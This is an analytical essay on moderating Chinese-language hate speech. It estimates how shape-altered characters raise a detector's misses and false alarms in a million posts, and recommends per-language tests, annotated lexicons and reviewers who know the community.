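Platforms hold better evidence than any benchmark provides, since they know how many people review Chinese posts and how often users successfully appeal against a removal. The law partly determines what they publish. Under Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must report their moderation staff and the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. Chinese is not one of these languages, so a platform can comply without publishing figures for Chinese.

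The 2024 Chinese notice calls for removing irregular language and improving complaint channels. It does not call for a count of posts removed by mistake, and the revised language law does not require one. Liu and colleagues had access to a platform's internal records but report no error rate for the platform itself.

The evidence that multilingual moderation works less well in Chinese therefore comes mainly from tests, such as those in which safety classifiers scored lower on Chinese prompts than on English ones. Those tests don't measure what happens after a detector flags a post. A platform with a weak Chinese detector but many skilled reviewers could moderate better than one with a strong detector and no reviewers.

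The most useful figures would come from a random sample of posts in each language, including posts nobody had flagged. Trained reviewers would label the sample, and the platform would publish its miss rate and false-alarm rate for each language. Appeals alone are not enough, because they don't reveal hateful posts that stayed online, and users who expect to lose may never appeal wrongful removals.

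### Extra errors in a million posts

Without such figures, a worked example can at least show how disguises affect a moderator's workload. Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 1% are hateful, and a tenth of both the hateful and the harmless posts contain characters altered in shape. In SinoGlyphBench, Wang and colleagues found that such alterations raised the miss rate by 6.1 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 4.7. Applied to the million posts, these increases give:

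| | Posts | With altered characters | Increase in error rate | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 10,000 | 1,000 | 6.1 points | 61 misses |
| Harmless | 990,000 | 99,000 | 4.7 points | 4,653 false alarms |

Compared with its results on the same posts in plain spelling, the detector makes about 76 extra false alarms for every extra miss. The miss rate rises more than the false-alarm rate, but harmless posts far outnumber hateful ones. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each flagged post, the extra false alarms take almost 39 hours to check.

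The result depends heavily on the share of harmless posts that contain altered characters, which nobody has measured. If the share is 1% instead of 10%, the extra false alarms fall to 465. At about 0.13%, they would equal the 61 extra misses. Wan and colleagues found coded language of any kind in a higher share of restaurant reviews, 0.35%, but most of it was based on sound, not shape.

The example also assumes that the benchmark's error rates would hold on a platform. There are several reasons to doubt this:

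- The increases are averages over 12 models, and some of those models coped with altered characters much better than others.
- The benchmark's harmful class includes insults to individuals, so the rise in misses may be different for hate speech alone.
- Its harmless posts come from datasets about toxic language, and include counterspeech and quotations of hostile remarks. Ordinary posts about food or football should cause fewer false alarms.
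- It also counts posts that are too unclear to judge as harmless for this purpose, so some of the "false alarms" may be posts that a moderator would want to see.

The figure of 4,653 is therefore probably too high for most platforms. The example still shows why it is a mistake to judge a detector only by the disguised hate speech it catches. A change that caught 50 more of the hateful posts but also flagged thousands of harmless ones would not be worth making unless the platform had enough reviewers to check the flagged posts before removing any.

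### Consequences for multilingual moderation

A platform needs separate tests, and possibly separate cut-off scores, for each language it moderates. Hartmann and colleagues include separate results for every language among their ten requirements for a successor to Perspective, since one overall score can hide poor service to a smaller community. For Chinese, the test should include posts from the platform itself, because an English test translated into Chinese will miss most of the slang and nearly all of the disguised terms. The posts should be in both simplified and traditional characters if the platform's users write both.

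The platform should keep this labelled sample and rerun the detector on it to check for changes, including unannounced updates, and to compare a replacement with the old service before that service closes. It also needs to add new posts regularly, because a detector can keep its score on an old sample while missing newer slang. Reporting results on the old and new posts separately would show whether the detector or the language has changed.

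Lexicons need the same attention. A moderation team could copy the method of the ChineseHarm-Bench annotators, who added an entry whenever they confirmed a violation that no existing entry explained. Each entry should give the hostile meaning, the date and an example of harmless use, so that "Android" or "little fairy" does not become a banned word. The lexicon then serves as reference material for reviewers and large models, and a match leads to a review of the post rather than automatic deletion.

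Reviewers also need to know the community, not just the language. Even some of SWSR's annotators did not know that "marriage donkey" was an insult. A reviewer from the mainland may miss a Taiwanese political nickname, and a Taiwanese reviewer may not know why references to manhole covers offend people from Henan. Hiring such people costs more than running a detector, and Hartmann and colleagues note that platforms have cut their moderation staff since 2024. A platform with few Chinese reviewers could reserve them for posts that a detector classifies with low confidence or that two detectors classify differently.

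Finally, unusual spelling should not count as an offence in itself. People write 李姐, "Miss Li", for "understand" because it is funny, and others use homophones to discuss politics or avoid an overcautious filter. When a detector finds an odd spelling, it can work out the intended words and judge the post by their meaning. To check this, a platform should include harmless puns and abbreviations in its tests and report the false-alarm rate on them separately. If that rate is much higher than on ordinary harmless posts, the detector is flagging posts for their spelling.
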